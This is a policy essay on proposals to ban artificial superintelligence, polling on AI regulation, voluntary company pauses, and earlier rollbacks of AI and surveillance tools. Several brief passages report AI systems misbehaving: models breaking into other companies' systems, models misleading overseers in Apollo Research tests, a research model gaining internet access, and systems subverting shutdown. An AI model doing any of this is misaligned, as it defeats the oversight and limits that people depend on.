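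The signatories came from different professions and political camps. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who developed much of the science behind current AI; five Nobel laureates; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatures that autumn.

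The 2025 statement was aimed at something further off than the models companies were about to train when the 2023 letter came out, which probably made it easier for such different people to sign. It also left difficult questions open, such as who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Others presumably signed because they did want a ban, and legislators writing a bill would have to choose between the two positions.

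### What people tell pollsters

In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the institute published alongside the statement, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is safe and controllable. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits that figure into 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it and 34% who would accept it once it was confirmed safe. The poll also found that 73% wanted robust regulation of AI and only 5% supported unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. That goes too far, since some of the 95% may have had no opinion. A majority also expected somebody to build superhuman AI anyway, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

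Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a research group that polls on AI, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* gives these results:

| Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% for standards |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% to 21% for standards |
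| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% for the ban |

Campaigners for a ban could quote the last row as proof that voters want one, and opponents could quote the second as proof that they don't. Together with the 30% in the earlier poll, the results suggest that between a fifth and a third of Americans want a ban, and that many more would accept one if they thought the only alternative was to do nothing.

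Opinion of present AI has also worsened. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that Americans were using AI more while thinking less of it, and that a growing number thought it did more harm than good in their daily lives. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had cooled after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. Many people evidently use AI without being fond of it, although loss aversion would lead us to expect people to defend a product they use.

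None of these figures shows whether people would rather restrict future AI than present AI. To find out, a pollster would have to ask the same people about the same limit on a chatbot they use now and on one that nobody has built. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) came closer than most. Its questionnaire separated present from future AI and began with "immediate concerns" about programs already in use, such as biased or mistaken decisions. Even a poll that asked both questions would probably understate resistance to a rollback, because respondents would not actually have to give up a chatbot.

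### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont first tried to slow AI by limiting data centres. His March 2026 bill, *S. 4214* (2026), would stop companies from building AI data centres until Congress had passed laws to protect the public from AI. According to the draft text published by his Senate office (2026), it would also stop them from upgrading existing ones. Existing centres could keep running, so the bill combined grandfathering with a modification trigger, as the Clean Air Act had done for power plants. The Senate sent the bill to a committee.

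On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, took a more direct approach, announcing that they would introduce legislation to ban artificial superintelligence. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, justified the ban by citing that summer's incidents, in which AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other companies' systems. It also said that the companies had once promised to stop if this sort of thing happened. OpenAI had said it would "halt further development", and Anthropic had promised in 2023 to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

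The two lawmakers published the bill on 23 September. Its main provisions, in their summary and in press reports, are these:

- Nobody may develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, permanently.
- Work on advanced AI must pause at once. The pause covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, and ends when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules.
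- After the pause, a company needs a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It must submit plans before development and get final approval before release, as Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains.
- An individual who breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years, about the same as for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company faces the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the government dissolves it.
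- The United States must seek international agreements against superintelligence and use tools such as export controls to stop others from building it.

Companies have resisted this kind of rule most. The approval requirement goes further than SB 1047, which would have let developers judge for themselves whether a model was safe enough to release.

Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Developers' staff are among the few people who know what would be lost by banning an unreleased capability. The Alliance for Secure AI did not endorse the bill, even though it had rejected the House's weaker federal bill as too little. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, credited the sponsors with taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more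 measured approach".

The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, and ABC News considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Forkast called it a "legislative marker", meaning a statement of position. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will expire, and Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump could veto it, and he has resisted much milder controls.

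The sponsors also combined a popular ban on superintelligence with a less popular pause on AI development. Few people openly defend superintelligence, just as few defended cloning babies, but the pause's 10^25 threshold would affect every large developer's next product. Cloning bans failed in Congress when their sponsors insisted on the broader version.

### Would the ban cover models already on sale?

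Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists no exemption for models already released. The bill would ban both developing and deploying superintelligence, and a new department would supervise its destruction. A model already on sale would therefore become illegal if it met the definition of superintelligence.

The pause is milder, because it stops development and Casar said it would not cover all AI systems. Companies could probably keep selling their current models while the department wrote its rules. After that, they would need a charter to sell advanced AI, and many current models would count as advanced. GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, by outside estimates, and companies have been selling models above 10^26 since 2025. A threshold of 10^25 would have covered hardly any products in early 2023, but by late 2026 it covered the main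 products of the largest developers.

Whether the permanent ban covers any of them depends on how it defines superintelligence, which the sources report differently. The summary defines it as a system whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in "a broad range of domains or tasks", or one that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. Stan, reporting on the bill's text, describes a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. Neither definition specifies which humans the system is compared with.

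Suppose a laboratory tests a model on 100 kinds of mental work. The model does at least as well as the typical adult in 90 of them and better in 80. It does at least as well as the typical professional in each field in 60 and better in 45, and at least as well as the world's best expert in 10 and better in 5.

| Definition | Compared with the typical adult | Compared with the typical professional | Compared with the best expert |
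|---|---|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds humans in a broad range of tasks | Banned | Probably banned | Probably legal |
| Beats humans in most tasks | Banned | Legal | Legal |

Under the Statement on Superintelligence, only the comparison with the best expert would matter, and this model would be far from superintelligent.

The strongest models on sale in late 2026 are much like the invented one. They do better than a typical adult on most written tests and better than many professionals at programming and mathematics, though they still misread pictures that hardly anyone would. They would arguably already be illegal under the summary's wording if the standard is an ordinary adult. This is largely because the summary uses the word "match". People generally use "artificial general intelligence" for AI that equals human reasoning and "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses it, so a ban on matching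 humans covers both. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president said that it could qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

The bill's second definition covers systems able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". No model on sale seems capable of disempowering humanity. But undermining a government is a much lower bar, and a prosecutor could argue that a model that runs a large disinformation campaign meets it.

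Of the bill's criteria, current models come closest to meeting its "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include a model's ability to deceive people, modify its own functions, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In December 2024 Apollo Research reported that several models then on sale misled their overseers in tests when this served a goal they had been given. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. If any ability to deceive is enough, the list describes most chatbots.

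The consequences depend on what happens to a model with these characteristics, and the accounts differ on this too. Casar described a ban on such systems, and the 3 September announcement included systems that subvert shutdown commands in the ban. Under the later summary, the department would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", which would let a company keep selling an altered model. Users might hardly notice the change, as when spray cans lost their CFCs, whereas an outright ban would close services that millions of people use.

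Under a strict reading, this advance ban would therefore become a large rollback on the day it took effect. The sponsors could avoid that by setting the threshold at the level of the best human experts, or by exempting models already released. With the higher threshold, the ban would not restrict any current model. An exemption would need a rule about which modifications end it, because a developer could otherwise keep improving an exempt model until it was superintelligent.

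### Pauses and promises without a law

OpenAI paused some of its AI development twice in 2026, while Congress did nothing. On 18 August it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (Axios, August 2026). After a research model gained limited access to the internet, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It then resumed frontier training without a live internet connection and with a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026).

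Neither pause took a released product away from anyone, which fits the idea that it is easier to stop at an early stage. But the company chose when to stop and restart, and neither pause lasted more than two weeks. A year-long halt would affect investors more, even if customers kept every model they had.

Company leaders have also called for a general slowdown. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said something similar in February. By September technology executives were urging the United Nations to act, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). The condition that others pause too is reasonable from a company's point of view, because a developer that pauses alone loses customers to its rivals but roughly keeps its place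 if they pause as well. It also lets every company support a pause without having to start one.

A law would satisfy the condition, at least within one country, but the White House preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September, around the time the Senate's talks stalled, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, November 2026), "super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, so the accord's title does not refer to the systems that Sanders wants to ban. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December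 2026).

None of these steps limits what the companies may build. Still, legislators removed independent audits, among other duties, from the California and New York bills in 2025, and the largest developers have now agreed to them within a few weeks. Illinois had already made audits compulsory in July, so the concession was smaller than it would have been a year earlier. The companies can also drop a voluntary promise more easily than they could avoid a legal duty.

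### Lawsuits against slowing down and against carrying on

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, whatever their reasons. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for talks about safety, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

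Who the plaintiffs are matters more here than whether they are likely to win. Unlike the future car buyers of the 1960s, chatbot subscribers know they will be among the first customers for the next model, and they presumably pay partly because they expect the service to improve. Some sued over a slowdown that had barely begun. A future capability can therefore have defenders before it exists, if it will arrive as an update to something people already pay for.

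A second lawsuit, filed on 12 November, asks for the opposite. Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026) reports that the groups rely on Californian law against unfair business practices and quote the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. If they won, a court would impose a rule on future capabilities that no legislature had been willing to pass. The case is hard to win because judges are usually reluctant to decide such a large policy question under a general statute.

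An act of Congress would avoid both problems. Companies that stop because a law requires it have not made an agreement with each other, and Congress does not have to justify its decision under consumer law.

### Objections to a ban, and the replies

Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. To address this, the bill would make such an agreement American policy, and Sanders urged Trump to negotiate limits with President Xi. Representative Ro Khanna wanted an agreement on basic inspections and safety standards, a more modest start.

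America can pause AI development and stay ahead only if the pause is shorter than its lead. The bill sets no maximum length, so both opponents and supporters have good reason to ask for a fixed end date. The pause would last until a department that does not yet exist had hired its staff and written its rules, which could take years. EPA, with decades of experience, took five years to get from its first new asbestos rule to a ban on the remaining uses. An administration that disliked the pause could also end it quickly by staffing the department and issuing weak rules.

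**Vague definitions.** The table above shows how hard it is to define what would be banned. Supporters reply that laws often regulate categories whose edges need expert judgment. Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition for the bill, takes this argument from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who adds that it may be too late to act by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent. The argument is a good defence of the charter system, in which a developer asks first and experts decide, but a weaker defence of prison sentences, because American courts can strike down a criminal law if an ordinary person cannot tell what it forbids. The blinding-laser negotiators spent much of their effort on the word "specifically", even though they were describing a device that already existed.

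**Lost benefits.** Casar said he was excited by AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs", and many supporters of a ban want companies to build specialised tools instead of general systems. The 10^25 threshold leaves room for some of these tools. ESM3, a protein-design model released in 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the limit. But general models now do scientific work too, and specialised tools might not make the same discoveries.

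Patients who might lose a cure because of a ban don't know who they are, so they have no reason to lobby against it. That would change if a company could name a specific disease and a model that might have helped cure it, but that the company was not allowed to finish. Britain banned heritable changes to DNA in advance, then relaxed the ban when families could say exactly how it harmed them.

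## Restrictions on AI already in use

Britain relaxed its ban on heritable changes to DNA when identifiable families wanted something it prohibited. When an AI product is restricted after release, identifiable people want it back from the first day because they were already using it. Even so, governments and companies have withdrawn AI tools several times since 2019. Some of these withdrawals lasted, and one was reversed within days.

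### Users who lost a chatbot

On 31 March 2023, when ChatGPT was four months old, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority said the company had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI then blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy. In April the authority listed the changes it wanted, and OpenAI restored access on 28 April. By then it had explained more about how it used data, given Europeans a way to object to that use, and begun asking Italians to confirm that they were adults or had a parent's permission.

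Italy's data protection authority could act quickly against ChatGPT in 2023 because it was enforcing an existing law and didn't need a new vote. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Data on Google searches and on Tor, software that hides a user's location, suggested that more people were getting around the block. The block was more effective at putting pressure on OpenAI than at restricting use. OpenAI changed its privacy practices to get the Italian market back, but the product it restored was nearly the same.

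OpenAI met more resistance when it withdrew a model itself. On 7 August 2025 it released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which many people were used to, from ChatGPT. Users complained that the new model was colder, and some said they had lost a friend. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and he did so within a week. OpenAI considered GPT-5 the better model, but a substitute softens a loss only if the people affected accept it as a substitute.

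OpenAI's second attempt to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT succeeded. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. If 400 million people used ChatGPT daily, that would still be 400,000 people. Some of them protested again, but OpenAI went ahead. By then it also had a legal reason to remove the model, because several families had sued, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to a relative's suicide.

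The six months between the two withdrawals worked much like the phase-in periods that Congress gave polluting factories. Most users had moved to newer models by the time they lost the old one. No government took part in either withdrawal, and if a regulator had ordered the first one, both the users and the company would probably have opposed it.

### Companion chatbots and minors

In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of conversations with one of them. Other families sued too. On 29 October 2025 the company said it would end open-ended conversations for users under 18 by 25 November, and it limited them to two hours a day until then. These users could still use the service to make things such as stories and videos. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which the families had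 also sued, agreed to settle several of the cases.

This was a real rollback, because teenagers lost the main thing they came for. Character.AI said that fewer than 10% of its users were minors, so it gave up a small part of its business to reduce a large legal risk. Teenagers also have little political influence, and many of their parents presumably supported the restriction.

Legislators won less than the families did, since neither New York's law nor California's barred anyone from using a chatbot. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, required companion services to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users regularly that they were not talking to a person. California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed on 13 October 2025, added a reminder to minors every three hours to take a break.

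California's legislature had also passed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging a child to hurt himself. Technology groups lobbied against it, and Newsom vetoed it the same day he signed SB 243. He wrote that its broad restrictions might unintentionally lead to a total ban on minors' use of such products. We can't tell how much the lobbying mattered, but Newsom's objection was serious. A general chatbot that helps with homework can also act as a companion, and a company cannot easily prove that the chatbot will never say something harmful.

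Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October 2025, the day before Character.AI's announcement. The bill would have banned AI companions for minors and required companies to check users' ages, but Congress did not pass it that year. Character.AI adopted on its own a limit that neither California nor Congress had managed to impose on the industry. The lawsuits probably influenced its decision more than the bills did, though a company that expects a ban has another reason to act before it is required to.

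### Grok and the ban on "nudifiers"

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X discovered that Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit photographs of real women to make them appear undressed. Users generated thousands of these images, including some of minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

Malaysia and Indonesia were the first countries to block Grok, according to *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026). The Malaysian regulator had written to X before the block and, according to Marketing-Interactive, found that X's replies of 7 and 9 January relied on users to report abuse and ignored the risks in the tool's design. It kept the block in place until X added effective safeguards. On 12 January the British regulator Ofcom (2026) opened a formal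 investigation into whether X had met its legal duties to protect people from illegal content.

By 15 January, X had announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to undress them (Abo Marq, 2026, *Indonesia and Malaysia Ban X's Grok After Backlash Over Creating Undressed Images*). Ofcom welcomed the change and continued its investigation. Malaysia and Indonesia restored access within weeks. As in Italy, regulators had cut off a whole service to change one part of it. The change was easier to accept this time because Grok's other functions survived and hardly anyone would publicly defend the one that was removed.

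The EU went further and banned "nudification" apps. The European Commission had proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, before the scandal, and the Parliament wanted the ban in the same law. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* quotes the negotiator Michael McNamara calling the ban "a key part of the Parliament's mandate". It covered products already on sale, and companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply, about eleven months after the scandal. The original AI Act, by contrast, took almost three years to get from proposal to parliamentary approval.

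The text, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, covers realistic sexual or intimate material showing an identifiable person who has not explicitly agreed to it, and also child sexual abuse material. A company may not sell a system in either of two situations:

- The system is intended to produce such material.
- Users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes, and the company has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this and to correct misuse.

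Somebody who uses a system professionally breaks the ban only if they use it for this purpose. An edit doesn't count as manipulation if it neither exposes more of a person's body nor changes the nature of a sexual act already depicted.

The second situation matters most for large companies. An ordinary image generator stays legal if its maker adds adequate safeguards, so its users lose only one function. A dedicated nudifier has no other function, but its makers have few respectable allies to defend them. Fines can reach €35m or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500m.

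The ban will be harder to enforce than it was to pass. The Brussels Times reports that in late November, 81 members of the Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing it. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes a service that gives new users their first few images free and asks only for an email address. Fining an anonymous website is harder than fining xAI, which has an office, a bank account and a reputation, because the website can close and reopen under another name.

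### Police facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares a face in an image with a database of known faces. When American cities began to restrict police use of it, officers stood to lose from the restrictions, while the people at risk from the software included everyone who walked past a camera.

San Francisco's supervisors voted 8–1 on 14 May 2019 to forbid the police and other city departments to use facial recognition, the first such ban by an American city. The police had stopped testing the technology in 2017. KQED's *San Francisco Bans Police, Municipal Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2019) reports that the supervisors did not debate the ban itself that day, but argued about other parts of the law, which required departments to get approval for surveillance tools they already had. Catherine Stefani, a former prosecutor, cast the only vote against. The ban did not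 cover businesses or the federally run parts of the airport, which removed other possible opponents.

Legislators in Washington, home to Microsoft and Amazon, tried to pass a moratorium the same year, but industry and police opposition gutted it, according to KQED. So even an early limit could fail where the companies that sold the technology had enough influence.

New Orleans acted later, when its police were already using facial recognition. The city had denied this for years. The council banned the technology in December 2020, a month after local journalists reported that officers were using it, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*. In July 2022 the council voted 4–2 to allow it again for investigating 39 listed crimes, Insurance Journal (2022) reports. Killings had risen to levels last seen in the mid-2000s, and the police superintendent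 had told reporters that his officers needed the technology. Carrier Management (2022) linked the retreat from such bans in several places to a surge in crime and to more lobbying by developers.

From 1 July 2021, Virginia barred local police, but not state police, from using facial recognition without the legislature's permission, according to EPIC's *Virginia to Ban Local Police from Using Facial Recognition* (2021). A year later, on 1 July 2022, a new law replaced the ban and allowed the technology for certain purposes under strict conditions. The Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) reports that most members of both parties voted for the new law in both chambers, including every senator in the Legislative Black Caucus. The association represents companies that sell facial recognition products, but the votes are on the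 public record.

Virginia legislators lifted the state's ban on police use of facial recognition, but almost no department went on to use it. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies 2025 Report* (2025) found that no police department in the state had reported using facial recognition in 2023 or 2024. In a follow-up survey, 151 of 154 departments said they had not used it, most often because they lacked the money or had never considered it. New Orleans fits the explanation that San Francisco's ban survived because its police had not come to rely on the technology, but Virginia fits it badly. Police forces can evidently fight for the option to use a tool, much as AI companies fight for models they have not finished.

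San Francisco's ban has also weakened in practice. Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition* describes a Washington Post investigation which found that San Francisco's police had asked other forces at least five times to run searches for them. In March 2024 the city's voters approved Proposition E, which loosened the rules on police cameras and drones. The facial recognition ban remained law, but 48 Hills' *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* reported in July 2026 that the campaign group Secure Justice was suing the city for violating it.

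New outright bans on police use of facial recognition have become rare in the US, while milder limits have spread. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counts roughly 18 cities with bans by the end of 2020, five more in 2021 and none in the next two years, though it omits a 2023 ban in Anchorage, Alaska. Tech Policy Press' *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* reports that the number of states limiting police use rose from 12 in 2022 to 15 at the end of 2024. These limits include requiring a warrant or allowing use only for listed serious crimes, and Virginia's are among the stricter ones. Police can still use the technology under these limits, which may last longer than the bans civil liberties groups could have won.

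#### Live recognition in New Orleans

Most police forces use facial recognition to identify a suspect from a photograph after a crime. Live recognition scans people as they walk past cameras and can follow them across a city. American police largely avoided live recognition for two decades, although no national law prohibited it. Tampa tried it in 2001 and dropped it after it failed to find anyone in the police database. Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, adds that Chicago and Detroit bought similar technology but never switched it on because they realised the public would object strongly.

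Live facial recognition came to New Orleans through Project NOLA, a private charity founded by a former police officer that runs more than 5,000 cameras on private property. In 2022 it added live recognition and began sending officers alerts about people on its own watch lists. About 200 of the cameras could perform live recognition by late 2025. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reports that the police chief, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the alerts in April 2025 because they might be illegal, then asked the council for looser rules. Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025) reports that a proposed ordinance to allow police to cooperate with Project NOLA did not advance.

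Emails that a privacy researcher obtained show that officers were still sending photographs to Project NOLA in November 2025, despite the refusal. When he complained, the police department replied that such requests did not count as "use" of facial recognition. Stanley works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which opposes the programme, but the emails come from the police department's records.

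Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live biometric recognition in public places, except to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in serious crimes. Each use needs permission from a judge or an independent authority, though in an emergency police may start first and request permission within 24 hours. A country must pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions. The exceptions give the officers who would miss the technology most a legal way to use it, so they have less reason to demand a repeal.

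### Which rollbacks lasted

A rollback might be easier when the public can identify victims, the restriction is narrow, the technology has few defenders, and people have a substitute for what they lose. The table gives a rough judgment of each case on these four factors. San Francisco's ban is included for comparison, although it took almost nothing away.

| Restriction | Identifiable victims | Narrow | Few defenders | Substitute | Result |
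|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | No | No | No | Few | Lifted after four weeks |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Few | Yes | No | Yes, but unpopular | Reversed within days |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Went ahead |
| Character.AI's limits on minors, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial | Went ahead |
| California's AB 1064, 2025 | Yes | No | No | Unclear | Vetoed |
| EU nudifier ban, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In force |
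| San Francisco facial recognition, 2019 | Few | Yes | Yes | Other police methods | In force, sometimes evaded |
| New Orleans facial recognition, 2020 | Few | Yes | No | Other police methods | Partly reversed in 2022 |
| Virginia facial recognition, 2021 | Few | Yes | No | Other police methods | Replaced in 2022 |

The number of defenders matches the results best, though partly because defenders are easiest to notice when they win. Identifiable victims helped the case for restricting nudifiers and companion chatbots, but AB 1064 failed despite them. The bans in Virginia and New Orleans did not last despite their narrow scope, and there the officers who wanted the tool could point to the victims of murders they were trying to solve.

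### Licence-plate cameras, a case that does not fit

By these criteria, a surveillance tool that thousands of police officers use every day should be very hard to remove. Atlanta-based Flock Safety sells cameras that photograph passing cars and software that lets officers search for a vehicle across many places. The Atlanta area alone has about 5,000 licence-plate cameras. Police forces value the cameras, and no other tool easily replaces them.

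Yet American local governments have been getting rid of Flock's cameras. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) reports that 214 cities and counties had dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026. The count comes from Secure Justice, the group suing San Francisco. Smalley's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026) reports that two large Republican-led states also acted that month. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas stopped state agencies from paying for Flock cameras, and Florida barred all licence-plate readers from state highways.

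The backlash continued into November. San Diego's council voted unanimously on 16 November to end the city's Flock contract. PANA's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract, turn off ALPR cameras* (2026) says that several members changed their minds around the time it emerged that an officer may have used the cameras to track a domestic violence victim. Focal News' *New Bedford City Council Overrides Mayor's Veto, Bans Flock License Plate Cameras* (2026) reports that the council in New Bedford, Massachusetts, overrode the mayor's veto 8–3 to ban the city's use of the cameras.

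This is partly because the harm to victims used to be abstract, but by 2026 there were named officers and specific abuses. In Lufkin, Texas, prosecutors charged one officer with 100 felonies for misusing Flock's data. In Los Angeles, an audit alleged that over two months the police had investigated 161 car owners because Flock's system had wrongly flagged their vehicles as stolen. The cameras also record far more drivers than there are people who use the cameras, and those drivers can vote. If a chatbot were restricted, most of the people who lost access to it would be voters too.

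A city rents Flock's service for a fixed term, so the cameras go unless somebody decides to renew the contract. This reverses the bias towards the status quo that Fernandez and Rodrik described. The Los Angeles police declined to renew their contract in July, and New Bedford's had already expired when the council passed its ban. If the licence for an AI system lapsed after a few years, those who wanted to keep the system would likewise have to get the licence renewed.

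The evidence is limited because ending a contract with one company is a smaller step than banning a technology, and a city can buy licence-plate readers from a competitor. Los Angeles was still negotiating with Flock in September. San Francisco, which led the country in banning facial recognition, kept its AI-equipped plate readers even though a police audit in May 2026 found nearly 300 improper searches of the database in a year. Most of the cancellations are also only months old, whereas the bans in New Orleans and Virginia each lasted at least a year before legislators loosened them.

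## Lock-in and the timing of AI rules

Cities could drop Flock's cameras partly because their contracts ran out. Most technologies have no end date, and they get harder to remove the longer people use them. Collingridge warned that lawmakers who wait may face an entrenched technology. But if they act early, they may be left with a rule that no longer fits and has itself become hard to remove. The best time to set an AI rule depends largely on whether the technology or the rule would be easier to undo.

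### How an AI system becomes hard to remove

A successful AI system soon has users who rely on it, companies that have built it into their own products, and investors who have paid for the data centres that run it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) gives the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning. Governments can sometimes loosen this lock-in, though this takes concessions. Phase-in periods, free permits and substitutes all helped when Congress restricted factories, power plants and CFCs.

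Models with published weights are harder to restrict. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anybody who has a copy can run the model. Koonin (2026) points out in *Regulating AI Development* that people can copy weights in seconds, send them anywhere and run them without any sign that an outsider could detect. A government could still stop companies from selling access to such a model, but it could not recall the copies.

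Weights can also become public when the developer never meant to publish them. In early 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within days somebody had leaked it. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, cites the leak in *Why we should regulate AI before development*. The think tank argues that rules at the point of release come too late for a dangerous model, because thieves could take it even if its developer kept it in-house.

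### How a rule becomes hard to remove

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, or Red Flag Act, is the usual example of a rule that outlived its purpose. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), an article in the Washington University Law Review, tells its history. Steam traction engines weighing up to fourteen tons were frightening horses and had caused fatal accidents. Parliament limited them to four miles an hour on open roads and two in towns, and required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag. Railway companies and the horse-drawn carriage trade had lobbied for strict limits because they feared the competition.

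In 1878 Parliament ended the nationwide flag requirement and let the attendant walk closer to the vehicle, but it kept the speed limits. In the 1880s and 1890s inventors were building cars that weighed about a ton, and the law treated them like traction engines. Parliament exempted them from those rules in 1896 and raised their speed limit to fourteen miles an hour.

The 1865 Act restricted traction engines that were already on the roads and, by accident, future cars as well. Nobody made or drove light cars in 1865, so nobody objected on their behalf or explained to Parliament why the rule would not suit them. Some commentators blame the Act for Britain's loss of its early lead in cars to France, Germany and the United States. That is hard to test, because the petrol car dates only from the mid-1880s and the old limits held it back for about ten years.

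Numbers written into a law can go out of date much faster. SB 1047 covered only models that exceeded both 10^26 training operations and a training cost of $100m. In 2024 roughly the same models exceeded each threshold. But the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, had projected that the price of 10^26 operations would fall from about $155m in 2024 to $31m in 2029, or about 28% a year. At that rate, by 2026 a developer could have trained a model of that size for about $81m, and the bill would not have covered it. A state agency could have changed the compute threshold from 2027, but it had no power to lower the cost threshold.

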